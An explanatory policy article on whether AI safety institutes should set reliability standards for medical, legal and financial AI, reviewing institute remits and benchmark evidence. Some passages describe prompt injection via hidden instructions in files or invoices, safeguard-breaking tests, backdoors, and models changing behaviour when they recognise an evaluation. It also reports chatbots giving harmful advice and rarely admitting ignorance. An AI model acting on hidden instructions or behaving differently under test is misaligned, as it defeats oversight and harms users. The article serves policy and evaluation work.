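# Should national AI safety institutes set reliability standards for medicine, law and finance, or keep to frontier risks?

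## What AI safety institutes are and why their remit is disputed

An AI safety institute is a government technical body that tests and studies advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Others followed, and the network that links them now includes ten governments, counting the European Union as one. The institutes are best known for testing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, for severe dangers. They test whether a model could help someone attack computer networks or build a biological weapon, and whether people could lose control of it.

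People also ask these models medical, legal and financial questions, and a wrong answer about a drug dose or a filing deadline causes harm of a more ordinary kind. Some people want the institutes to set accuracy standards for these uses, while others want them to keep to the severe risks.

### From a taskforce to a network

The model for national AI safety institutes came from Britain. In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, with about £100 million, to build government expertise on the most advanced AI models. It renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute in November, around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, joined the summit's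 session on testing, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said the public would no longer have to rely on AI companies "marking their own homework". The deal was voluntary, but Sunak expected that binding requirements would probably have to follow, the Jersey Evening Post reported in *AI Safety Institute will make UK a 'global hub', Rishi Sunak says*.

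The founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave the new body the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The case for a state body was that developers were testing their own models with no common standard of quality, and outsiders could not check the results. Some tests also depend on secret national-security knowledge that only governments hold.

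The US Commerce Department placed its institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, and Japan set one up in February 2024. Britain and the US have since dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names, while Japan has kept it. The British institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on 14 February 2025, according to UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and since autumn 2026 it has officially been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

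According to its 2024 mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, building on a statement of intent from the Seoul summit that May. Its founding members were institutes and offices from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) and made the United Kingdom its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

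### What the institutes do, and what they cannot do

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, published in October 2024 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, is the standard description of these bodies. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) compared the British, American and Japanese institutes and found that all three are technical government bodies, have a mandate tied to the safety of advanced AI rather than to everything a government does about AI, and have no regulatory power.

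An AI safety institute's government status helps it obtain models for testing, because companies that refuse risk firmer measures later. It can also give the institute access to sensitive information from other agencies. Its narrow mandate lets a small expert staff keep up with a technology that changes much faster than most fields of policy. Its lack of regulatory power spares it the procedures, and some of the politics, of deciding who may sell what. Araujo and colleagues think most countries are wise to withhold that power, though they grant that a regulator with its own technical experts might write better rules.

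The institutes work on research, standards and cooperation, all of which involve evaluations, or structured tests of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. By May 2024 the British institute had tested whether models could facilitate cyberattacks, whether they had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, whether they could carry out chains of actions in ways that people might find hard to control, and how easily users could get round their safeguards. It had also publicly released Inspect, its software for running such tests. The American institute had drafted guidance for developers on managing the risk of misuse. Japan's institute had announced that it would do no research and development of its own, and planned to examine evaluation methods and draw on the work of partners abroad. In one example of cooperation, the British institute tested Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet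 before its release in 2024 and shared the results with its American counterpart.

That kind of test requires pre-deployment access, a developer's permission to examine a model before its public release. In most countries, a developer can refuse. Araujo and colleagues cite press reports that some companies had failed to cooperate with the British institute, which the institute denied. A bad result does not stop a release either. The UK government wrote in the founding paper that the institute "is not a regulator", that it would not be responsible for release decisions, that its evaluations were not pass/fail tests, and that it would not aim to designate any system as "safe".

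ABC News, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), contrasted CAISI with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and prescribes national standards. CAISI relies on voluntary agreements and has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

The European Union is the main exception. Its AI Office does much of what an institute does, including evaluating general-purpose models, but it also has powers to enforce the EU's AI Act.

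### Products, regulators and rules

The people who argue about the institutes' remit often use the words "model", "regulator" and "standard" loosely, and the looseness matters.

A model is the trained system. Users interact with a product, which combines a model with instructions, data, tools and an interface. Much of the literature calls a product a "system" or "application". In an example from Singapore's institute, a general-purpose model that makes things up may invent a historical fact, while a shop's customer-service chatbot with the same weakness may invent a refund policy. If the chatbot can also take actions, it may pay out the wrong refund or report a payment that it never made. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) concludes that a model with a strong score on a public leaderboard may still fail once a company has connected it to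 its own data, filters and procedures.

An institute that tests a model on medical questions has not tested the hospital software built on it. The AI Verify Foundation observed in *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* that much current work looks at the safety of foundation models (the large general models on which companies build products) and neglects the reliability of finished applications, even though a clinical use tolerates less error than a customer-service one.

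A sector regulator has legal powers over one field, such as medicines, banking or legal services. It can refuse a licence, order a recall or fine a firm, depending on its statute. An AI safety institute usually has none of these powers, but it does have people who know how to test AI, and many sector regulators are short of them.

A voluntary standard is a published specification that becomes binding only if a law, regulator or contract adopts it. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization usually write these standards, slowly and with wide consultation, and AI safety institutes mostly contribute material. In line with this role, the US commerce secretary instructed CAISI in 2025 to develop guidelines and help industry develop voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*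 (2026).

A voluntary standard can carry a good deal of force without being law. According to Araujo and colleagues, no company has to follow the EU's codes of practice for general-purpose models, but one that declines must prove in another, more burdensome way that it complies with the AI Act. Anyone who proposes that an institute write only voluntary standards for medical AI has to consider how hospitals, insurers and courts might later use them.

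### The question, and four ways to answer it

A sector reliability standard is an agreed way to measure how often and how badly an AI system errs in a specified professional use, plus the level of performance it must reach. A frontier risk test checks whether a model could cause or help cause severe harm. The question is whether a government should add reliability standards for medicine, law and finance to its institute's remit (the tasks it formally gives the institute) or limit that remit to frontier risks. Someone who thinks AI in hospitals badly needs such standards may still want another body to set them.

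The founding texts do not settle whether the institutes' remit includes the reliability of professional advice. The British paper defined AI safety broadly, as the prevention of physical, psychological, social or economic harms, "deliberate or accidental", to individuals as well as nations. That definition covers harm to a patient who takes the wrong dose on a chatbot's advice. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the same summit, emphasised frontier risks and expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The British paper's list of early testing priorities for the institute included biased outputs and psychological harm along with weapons and loss of control, but not the accuracy of professional advice.

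"Setting standards" also covers at least four things an institute could do about everyday accuracy, and they differ greatly in cost and authority.

An institute could publish test methods, which is the lightest form of involvement and something the institutes already do in general form. In July 2026 the network completed its first best-practice document, for outside evaluators. NAAIMES (2026) presented such evaluators as crucial to the trusted adoption of advanced AI. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guidance covers how to define a test's purpose, choose benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), make results comparable, draw out a model's full ability and keep records. Singapore's media and technology authority, IMDA, has gone further for finished applications. Its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications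 for Safety and Reliability* sets out methods for five risks and advises on what scores are good enough. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind behind chatbots.) A medical version would have to be more specific. For instance, to test software that writes up consultations, Singapore AISI recommends summaries of real clinical exchanges over multiple-choice questions.

An institute could run the tests itself, but it would need suitable data, doctors or lawyers to judge the answers, and access to products as well as models. The number of products would make this difficult, since every hospital or bank may configure its own. Governments can also arrange for others to do the testing. A Singaporean pilot described by the AI Verify Foundation paired 17 organisations that were using AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms.

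An institute could set pass levels, which would require judging how much error people should tolerate as well as measuring it. Suppose a dosing tool is right 99 times in 100, and junior doctors are right 97 times. Whether the tool is good enough depends on what happens the hundredth time, and no test can determine that. Guidance from Singapore AISI notes that there is no universal threshold and offers two partial substitutes. Evaluators can list failures they will not accept whatever the average score, and they can compare a product with its earlier versions, similar products or human performance. The guidance lists rigorous benchmarks for healthcare, law and finance as an open problem.

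Or it could certify that a named product has met the level, which is the heaviest commitment. A certificate would require monitoring and repeated tests, because a product's behaviour may shift when its maker changes a component or when users begin to treat it differently. The institute would also have to deal with firms whose products failed, and with the public when a certified product hurt someone. Certification comes close to designating systems as safe, which the British founding paper ruled out.

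An institute can do some of these activities without the others. It might publish a method and leave the pass level to a medicines regulator, or set a level and let private firms run the tests. Someone can consistently favour published methods and oppose certification if they think that institutes are good at measurement but that decisions about acceptable risk to patients belong with a body that has legal powers and is accountable for using them. People who disagree about whether institutes should "do reliability" may have different activities in mind.

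### The main positions

Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* argues that the American institute should be dedicated to frontier models and to specific, realistic risks to national security and public safety. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* favours a broader idea of safety, with measurable standards and tools like those of medical-device law. The Ada Lovelace Institute's critique, *Safety first?* (2024), would fit the British institute into a wider system of governance. Araujo and colleagues would leave the effects of AI within each sector largely to the agencies that already govern that sector, though they allow that an institute could lend those agencies expertise. A related position divides the work, with institutes supplying the methods and regulators deciding what is good enough.

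Some critics, mostly American, object to the focus on safety itself because they think it harms innovation and competitiveness. A related debate concerns whether the law should regulate AI models or how people use them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, reject both approaches and would regulate the large developers as companies. That debate is about legal duties, and taking a side in it does not commit anyone to a view on the institutes. Someone who wants the law to govern uses could still want a technical body with no legal powers to work out how to measure a medical chatbot's errors.

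## What a reliability standard measures and what a frontier risk test measures

A reliability standard concerns the errors a model makes in ordinary use, such as a medical chatbot's mistakes. A frontier risk test is meant to find the worst thing that a determined person could get a model to do, such as help build a weapon, or that the model might do without anyone asking. This difference affects who picks the test cases, how many they need and what they can conclude from a good result.

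### Building a reliability standard

A reliability standard starts with an intended use that is specific enough to test, such as "advises an adult in Britain with new symptoms whether to stay at home, see a doctor or call an ambulance". Unlike "gives medical advice", which is too broad to test, this description establishes who is asking, what they are likely to know and how a wrong answer would harm them.

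The tester then needs cases that resemble that use. Exam questions are plentiful, but few patients describe their symptoms the way an examiner would. In law, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), people without a lawyer often describe their problem in lay terms or start from a popular misconception, and a model may base its answer on that misconception. Questions written by lawyers would not expose that failure.

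Each case also needs an expert reference answer, which is expensive to produce. For *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of legal research, 15 practising attorneys wrote and reviewed 413 questions on US law. Each question took about four hours of attorney time, or some 1,650 hours in all. A legal answer can also be right in one place and wrong in another. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a cited authority must be real and must also support the claim in the relevant jurisdiction, on the relevant date and in the relevant court. Experts also disagree about which answers are right. When attorneys graded the same answers for *Legal Research Bench*, they agreed with one another on 83.4% of the individual points, which limits how precisely anyone can set a pass level.

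Errors then need to be weighted by the harm they do. Sending home a patient with a failing airway may kill them, whereas sending someone with a cold to the doctor wastes an appointment. The definition of a harmful error can change the headline figure severalfold. In *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, the rate of under-triage (advice less urgent than the case requires) ran from 2% to 17.2% across studies, and the lowest figure may reflect a narrower definition that counted only harmful errors. *Finance Agent v2* (2026), a test by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, marks certain facts as "dealbreakers" and gives zero to any answer that misses one, whatever else it gets right. Ruani's *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian, or therapist* proposes scoring health answers for incompleteness, deceptiveness and potential for harm as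 well as inaccuracy. One of Ruani's examples is a man who asked ChatGPT for a substitute for table salt, took the sodium bromide it suggested and ended up in hospital with bromide poisoning.

A single average can hide a group for whom the product works badly, so a standard has to report results by language, patient group or type of problem. On average, the models that Drozdov and colleagues tested gave fully correct answers to 44.2% of health-law questions and 14.9% of family-law questions. Results in one legal system also may not carry over to another. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator judged that 66.9% of the models' references to precedents were hallucinations (invented or misquoted), compared with 14.8% of references to statutes.

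Somebody must then choose a pass level, preferably before seeing any results, and keep checking after release, since a new model can make a product worse. On the leaderboard of Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), which continues the test by Drozdov and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 48.1% of questions fully correctly, while the later GPT-6 Sol answered 28.9%. A law firm whose supplier switched from the older model to the newer one might have ended up with a worse research tool without knowing it.

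### Building a frontier risk test

A frontier risk test starts with a threat scenario, which names an actor, a goal and the steps between them. For example, the scenario might involve a small group with some laboratory training that wants to produce a dangerous pathogen. The tester identifies where such a group would normally get stuck and checks whether the model can get them past those points. Carrying out the whole plan would be dangerous, so testers use harmless stand-ins for the difficult steps. Hardly any real user would ask such questions, but that does not matter for this kind of test.

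Next, the frontier tester tries to draw out the model's full ability, whereas a reliability test should take the product as users find it. The frontier tester gives the model tools, time and expert instructions, and may ask the developer for a version without safeguards, because a serious attacker would look for ways round them. Drozdov and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 answered 42.9% of the legal questions fully correctly when it could search the web and case law, but only 8.7% when it had to reply once without tools. If a cyberattack test had a similar gap, a tester who tried only the model without tools would badly underestimate the danger.

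For the same reason, a success in a frontier test is stronger evidence than a failure. Completing the dangerous task shows that the model can do it, but a failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the tester did not find the right approach, or that the model recognised the test. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical chatbots, cites earlier evidence that language models alter their behaviour when they recognise an evaluation. This is a much bigger problem in a test for loss of control than in a medical test.

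The tester also needs to know what people can manage without the model. A chatbot adds little risk by repeating a recipe that anyone can find in a library. Specialists call the model's added contribution "uplift". The cleanest way to measure it is to randomly assign people to work with the model or with only the internet and books, and compare how far each group gets. Tests for loss of control mostly lack this step because they are concerned with what the model does by itself.

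Finally, there is a threshold for action, a level of ability that triggers an agreed response, such as adding safeguards, restricting access or delaying a release. Developers generally write these thresholds into their own safety policies. Like a pass level, a threshold depends on a judgement about acceptable risk, but whoever sets it has far less experience to go on.

### How many cases are enough

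Suppose a medical chatbot answers 300 representative cases without an error. Its true error rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At an error rate of 1%, that chance is about 5%, and at any higher rate it is lower. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 1%.

For other sample sizes, setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *p* close to 3/*n*, so the upper bound on the error rate is about 1% after 300 cases without an error and about 0.1% after 3,000. If the chatbot makes three errors in 300 cases, the observed rate is 1% but the upper bound rises to about 2.6%.

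Suppose the standard requires an error rate below 1% in each of ten languages. A tester who divides 300 cases among them has 30 per language, and 30 answers without an error show only that the rate is probably below 10%. Showing that it is probably below 1% takes about 300 cases per language, or 3,000 in all. At the four expert hours per question that Drozdov and colleagues needed, that would be 12,000 hours of work. Translating the questions would save some of that work in medicine, but less in law, where the right answer differs between countries.

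A rule of "no errors in 300" would also often fail good products. A chatbot with a true error rate of 0.3% would fail about six times in ten. With 1,000 cases, the standard could allow four errors and still keep the upper bound below 1%, and the same chatbot would pass about four times in five. These figures hold only if the test cases resemble what real users will ask.

This method does not work well for rare catastrophes. If the feared event happens once in ten million conversations, a tester would need about 30 million conversations without one to rule out a higher rate. A bigger problem is that an attacker keeps trying until something works, instead of drawing questions at random. Suppose a safeguard blocks a dangerous request 99 times in 100, and an attacker makes 300 attempts that succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.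 A 1% failure rate might be tolerable in a chatbot that advises on colds, but here a single success may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Frontier testers count successes on the component tasks, but they cannot turn that count into a rate of disasters because there is no collection of past disasters to sample from.

### What the medical studies found

A trial at Oxford gives the clearest evidence that a model's score can be a poor guide to how well its users will do. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 British adults between August and October 2024 and gave them everyday medical scenarios. The participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or,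 in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course in less than 44.2%. They chose the right course no more often than the control group, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, so the uplift, which is what a frontier test measures, was zero or negative.

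In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's opening message left out information the model needed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but only 34% of the conditions they suggested were correct, and users were poor at picking out the correct ones. Two users described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got advice to lie down in a dark room, while the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

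The cheaper substitutes for a human trial did not predict these results. Scores on medical exam questions were largely uncorrelated with how people did in the trial. Simulated patients played by a language model named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results for a given scenario were unrelated to those of real people. A reliability standard for a chatbot that serves the public therefore probably needs trials with the public, which cost far more than a question bank.

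The three models are old, so 34.5% is not a sensible estimate for a chatbot of late 2026. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but did not know whether users would benefit. The gap between how models score alone and how people score when using them is the finding most likely to hold for newer models, but someone needs to repeat the trial with current products to find out.

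A newer product, ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, has been tested, but the result is harder to interpret. OpenAI says more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every day, according to Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026). In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health on 60 written cases, each in 16 variants. In 33 of 64 answers about emergencies (52%), it told the patient to see a doctor within a day or two when the patient should have gone to the emergency department at once.

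The 64 answers came from four written cases covering two conditions, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The product made no such errors in another 128 answers about textbook emergencies such as stroke. The 64 answers exposed a serious weakness with asthma but could not establish how often the product misses emergencies in general. The comparison by race was weaker still, because the data were compatible with under-triage being anywhere from 8 percentage points less common to 14 points more common among Black patients than among white patients.

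Fraile Navarro and colleagues then ran the same 60 cases, without the variants, through six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the four emergency cases, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original prompt, which required a letter from A to D, and 50% of the time when they answered patient-style messages in their own words. In a separate asthma case, the format had the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 multiple-choice answers and in all 25 free-text ones. ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, where the researchers work, so their results do not show that it triages safely. But a standard that fixes one answer format may be measuring the effect of that format, and its designers should check whether the result holds when the format changes.

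*ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* compared 16 ChatGPT models on 45 cases, ten times each, and found that newer models were no better overall at advising people when to seek care. The best model, o1-mini, scored 78%. All 16 models predate the current generation.

The best result for medical AI comes from a much narrower use, breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to one of two kinds of screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, AI sent each scan to one radiologist or two and helped them spot tumours. Radiologists found 80.5% of the cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with no difference in false alarms.

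This trial had nearly everything a reliability standard needs, including a pass level that the researchers set beforehand. The most important outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round. AI would pass if the researchers could be confident that it raised this rate by no more than 20%. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 1.18, so AI passed narrowly, just under the limit of 1.20. Interval cancers are so rare that even with 106,000 women, the trial could not establish that AI reduces them.

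The trial also took years. The last women joined in December 2022, and the results on interval cancers appeared in January 2026. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that the software was Transpara 1.7.0, so the evidence is about that version as used by Swedish radiologists. A trial like this would be too slow for a chatbot whose maker replaces the model every few months.

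### What the legal and financial studies found

In law, the result depends heavily on what counts as a pass. Drozdov and colleagues tested 13 models released between February and June 2026 and accepted an answer only if it met every requirement and its sources checked out. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with 42.9%, or 85.4% with partial credit. On a different test of legal work, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 met 93.6% of the individual criteria but fully completed only 14.2% of the tasks. The second figure is much lower because missing one criterion is enough to fail a task. For example, a model that independently met each of 30 criteria 93.6% of the time would meet all 30 about 14% of the time.

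The strict rule suits a lawyer who would file the answer as it stands better than one who would check and complete a draft. Whoever writes a standard has to decide which use it is for, and the same model could pass a standard written for one use and fail a standard written for the other.

The best scores are rising with newer models. By 5 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the Legal Research Bench leaderboard with 55.8%, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.8%. Two weeks later, the best score was 27.1% on Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), which tests models on legal work with files and spreadsheets. Progress is uneven, as the drop from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol shows, and *From Process to Evidence* (2026) reports similar reversals in how well models check citations.

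These leaderboards list no human scores, so they cannot show whether a careful lawyer would score above 56% under the same rule. An earlier study, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), did compare AI products with lawyers. Lawyers and law librarians graded answers to 200 US legal research questions from July 2025 without knowing who or what had written them. Four AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%, though the lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question. These results call for caution because suppliers could withdraw their products before publication, at least one supplier was a Vals AI customer, and partial credit favours long answers that cover more points. Still, the study is the best evidence here that a standard requiring near-perfection from AI might require more than clients get from people.

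In finance, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best score on Finance Agent v2 in June 2026, at 57.9%. When Vals AI required a perfect answer, no model reached 46%, and in the hardest categories, which include building a valuation model, the best score was 23%. Claude Opus 4.7 had reached 64.4% a month earlier on Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* (2026), and The Decoder reported 48.3% for OpenAI's older o3 when the original test came out. Vals AI made the questions harder and the grading stricter for version 2, so the lower scores do not show that models got worse.

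All these questions cover work that junior bankers do with company filings, so they reveal little about how well models answer a household's questions about a pension or a tax bill. The closest evidence comes from the Open Data Institute, a British research body, which tested a range of models, including Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o, with more than 22,000 prompts about benefits, tax and health. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, many answers were correct, but quality varied considerably on specialised questions, and the chatbots rarely admitted that they did not know. For Guardian's Allowance, a payment to people raising a child whose parents have died, one model's answer wrongly listed the child's death as a requirement.

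### Cases between the two categories

Counting errors in a sample works well when mistakes are accidental, roughly independent and individually tolerable. Some harms don't meet all three conditions but still aren't frontier risks in the usual sense.

If an AI agent that pays a company's bills misreads an invoice and pays the wrong supplier, that is a reliability error, and a tester can sample payments and count the errors. The tester also needs to weight each error by the money lost. An agent that gets one payment in 100 wrong by $5 loses $50 per thousand payments, while one that sends $50,000 to a stranger once in 10,000 payments loses an average of $5,000 per thousand. A test of 300 payments would have only a 3% chance of catching the second agent's error. If the stranger caused that error by hiding an instruction in the invoice, sampling ordinary invoices won't reveal the problem, and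 the tester has to attack the agent as a criminal would. The same product therefore needs both kinds of test, even though a misreading and an attack may lose the same amount.

A chatbot that worsens a mental health crisis is harder to classify as a reliability problem or a frontier risk. There is usually no attacker, and ordinary reliability tests can measure part of the problem. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health displayed its crisis-line banner in only 4 of 14 written cases about suicidal thoughts. In another case, the banner appeared in all 16 answers, but in none after the researchers added normal laboratory results. But a single failure can lead to a death, and some of the harm may build up over weeks. Ruani cites a lawsuit over the death of a 16-year-old boy after long exchanges with ChatGPT. Testing with single questions could not have revealed that risk.

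Rare failures are also hard to measure before release. If one health conversation in 100,000 went dangerously wrong, and each of the 40 million people who ask ChatGPT about health every day had one conversation, there would be 400 such failures a day. A tester would need 300,000 graded conversations without a failure to show before release that the rate was lower. It seems more practical to serve the aim of a health standard by searching deliberately for conversations that go wrong, as frontier testers do, and monitoring the product closely after release.

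A reliability test would reward a model for writing a flawless imitation of a bank's letter, so accuracy is the wrong measure for fraud. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) argues more generally that text can manipulate people without being inaccurate, so rules built around accuracy miss it. A useful test for fraud would work like a frontier risk test. Testers would set up a scenario, make a serious attempt to get the model's help, and compare the result with what fraudsters already manage with templates and call centres. Unlike the harms that frontier risk tests usually cover, though, fraud consists of many separate losses that banks and police can count, so governments can correct a badly chosen threshold from experience. Whether fraud belongs in a remit limited to "severe" risks depends on whether severity means the damage per victim or the total.

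The last case is one model making the same mistake in thousands of firms. If 1,000 accountants each get 1% of tax questions wrong, independently, about ten of them will be wrong on any given question, and their clients can get a second opinion. If all 1,000 instead rely on the same model, also wrong on 1% of questions, they will all be wrong on the same one question in 100, and so will whoever gives the second opinion. A standard that tests each firm's product separately would record a 1% error rate every time, without showing that the errors are shared. Li and colleagues worry about a broader version of this, in which reliance on the same systems narrows the range of views in a society. Detecting the shared mistake means finding the questions that the most widely used models get wrong and tracing which firms depend on those models. Neither a test of one firm's product nor a test for dangerous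 abilities would do that.

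## The United States and the United Kingdom: remits centred on security

The American and British institutes both concentrate on security, and their governments have made that focus more explicit since 2023. Neither institute is responsible for measuring how often AI gives people wrong medical, legal or financial advice. Both still do some work on ordinary uses of AI, and the American institute has begun asking hospitals and banks what stops them from adopting it.

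The US commerce secretary set CAISI's remit, and British ministers set UK AISI's. Neither remit has its own statute, so a new secretary or minister can change an institute's work with a letter. The texts that define the remits are therefore mostly web pages, announcements and correspondence, often loosely worded.

### CAISI's six tasks

The official description of the American centre is NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It refers to "SI systems" because President Trump ordered the executive branch on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the Department of Commerce explains. CAISI's tasks are to:

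1. develop guidelines with the rest of NIST for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards;
2. make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests of abilities that may endanger national security;
3. assess what American and adversary systems can do, how far foreign systems have spread, and the state of international competition;
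4. look for security holes and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including hidden backdoors;
5. coordinate test methods and evaluations with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies and the White House science office;
6. represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and help secure American dominance of international standards.

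When CAISI tests for dangers to national security, it must focus on "demonstrable risks". The examples given are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but not loss of control. NIST does not define "demonstrable" in describing this task, but the word seems to refer to harms that a tester can show now rather than forecast. By that measure, a chatbot's wrong answers about asthma are also demonstrable, since researchers have counted them, but they fall outside the task because it covers only risks to national security.

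A reliability standard for medicine could fit under the first task, because its wording on voluntary standards is not limited to security. Industry would then write the standard with CAISI's help. The sixth task, which is to argue abroad against burdensome rules, makes such a standard less likely, because CAISI may hesitate to publish pass levels that a foreign regulator could turn into law.

The effect of the 2025 renaming is debatable. FedScoop judged at the time that the centre's main role was "more or less the same". Austin Mayron, CAISI's acting director in February 2026, described a shift away from "safety principles" and towards standards and innovation, according to a transcript in Digital Watch's *Agentic AI in Focus Opportunities Risks and Governance* (2026). These accounts can both be right, because CAISI still evaluates models for dangerous abilities, but Mayron also presented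 it as industry's "front door" to the US government, there to help companies flourish.

### What CAISI tests

CAISI's work closely follows the written list. In a March briefing, NIST (2026) described four kinds of evaluation, none of them in medicine, law or finance: national-security tests, quick assessments of Chinese models, tests of whether attackers can hijack AI agents, and automated tests of general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics.

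The national-security tests cover hacking, chemistry and biology. CAISI chairs a taskforce on them, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). The other members are the Pentagon, the Departments of Homeland Security and Energy, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. The National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, is presumably there for its knowledge of biology. The Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether many kinds of medical software may go on sale, is not a member.

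CAISI needs developers' consent to test models before release. On 5 May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Under the agreements NIST described in March, developers also waive their terms of service so CAISI can try to break the safeguards.

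This kind of access suits a frontier risk test but not a reliability standard, which needs the finished product. According to the March briefing, results are also shared confidentially, which can help a developer improve a model but doesn't help a hospital choose between two products.

CAISI publishes some of its work on Chinese models, including reports on DeepSeek's models and on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026. Part of this work concerns the answers that ordinary users get. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the government check Chinese models for "Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", and CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models advance the party's narratives. Such a check resembles a reliability test more than a weapons test, because the tester can ask the model ordinary questions, grade the answers and count the bad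 ones. CAISI would need doctors to grade answers about drug doses, but it would already be familiar with the basic procedure.

CAISI's work on agents is also close to everyday use. It built an imitation of Google's office software, used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files, and tested whether instructions hidden in such files could take over an AI agent. It also built a system that keeps searching for stronger attacks. NIST warns in its briefing that fixed security benchmarks often make models look more secure than they are against an attacker who adapts. For an agent that pays bills, CAISI would test whether a criminal could take it over with instructions hidden in an invoice, but not whether it misreads honest invoices.

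Some of CAISI's general guidance would help anyone measuring an AI system's errors. NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated evaluations, covers how to make test results valid, transparent and reproducible, and related publications cover statistics and monitoring after release. A hospital could use all of this, but it would have to find medical test cases elsewhere and decide for itself how much error to tolerate.

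### The listening sessions on healthcare, finance and education

In February 2026 CAISI announced virtual workshops for April on what helps and hinders AI adoption in healthcare, financial services and education, but not law. Organisations that wanted to take part sent in a page on the barriers they faced in one or more common uses of AI, according to NIST's *CAISI to Host Listening Sessions on Barriers to AI Adoption*. CAISI asked for examples of success and failure and what made the difference. It particularly wanted to hear from people who buy, evaluate and install AI systems.

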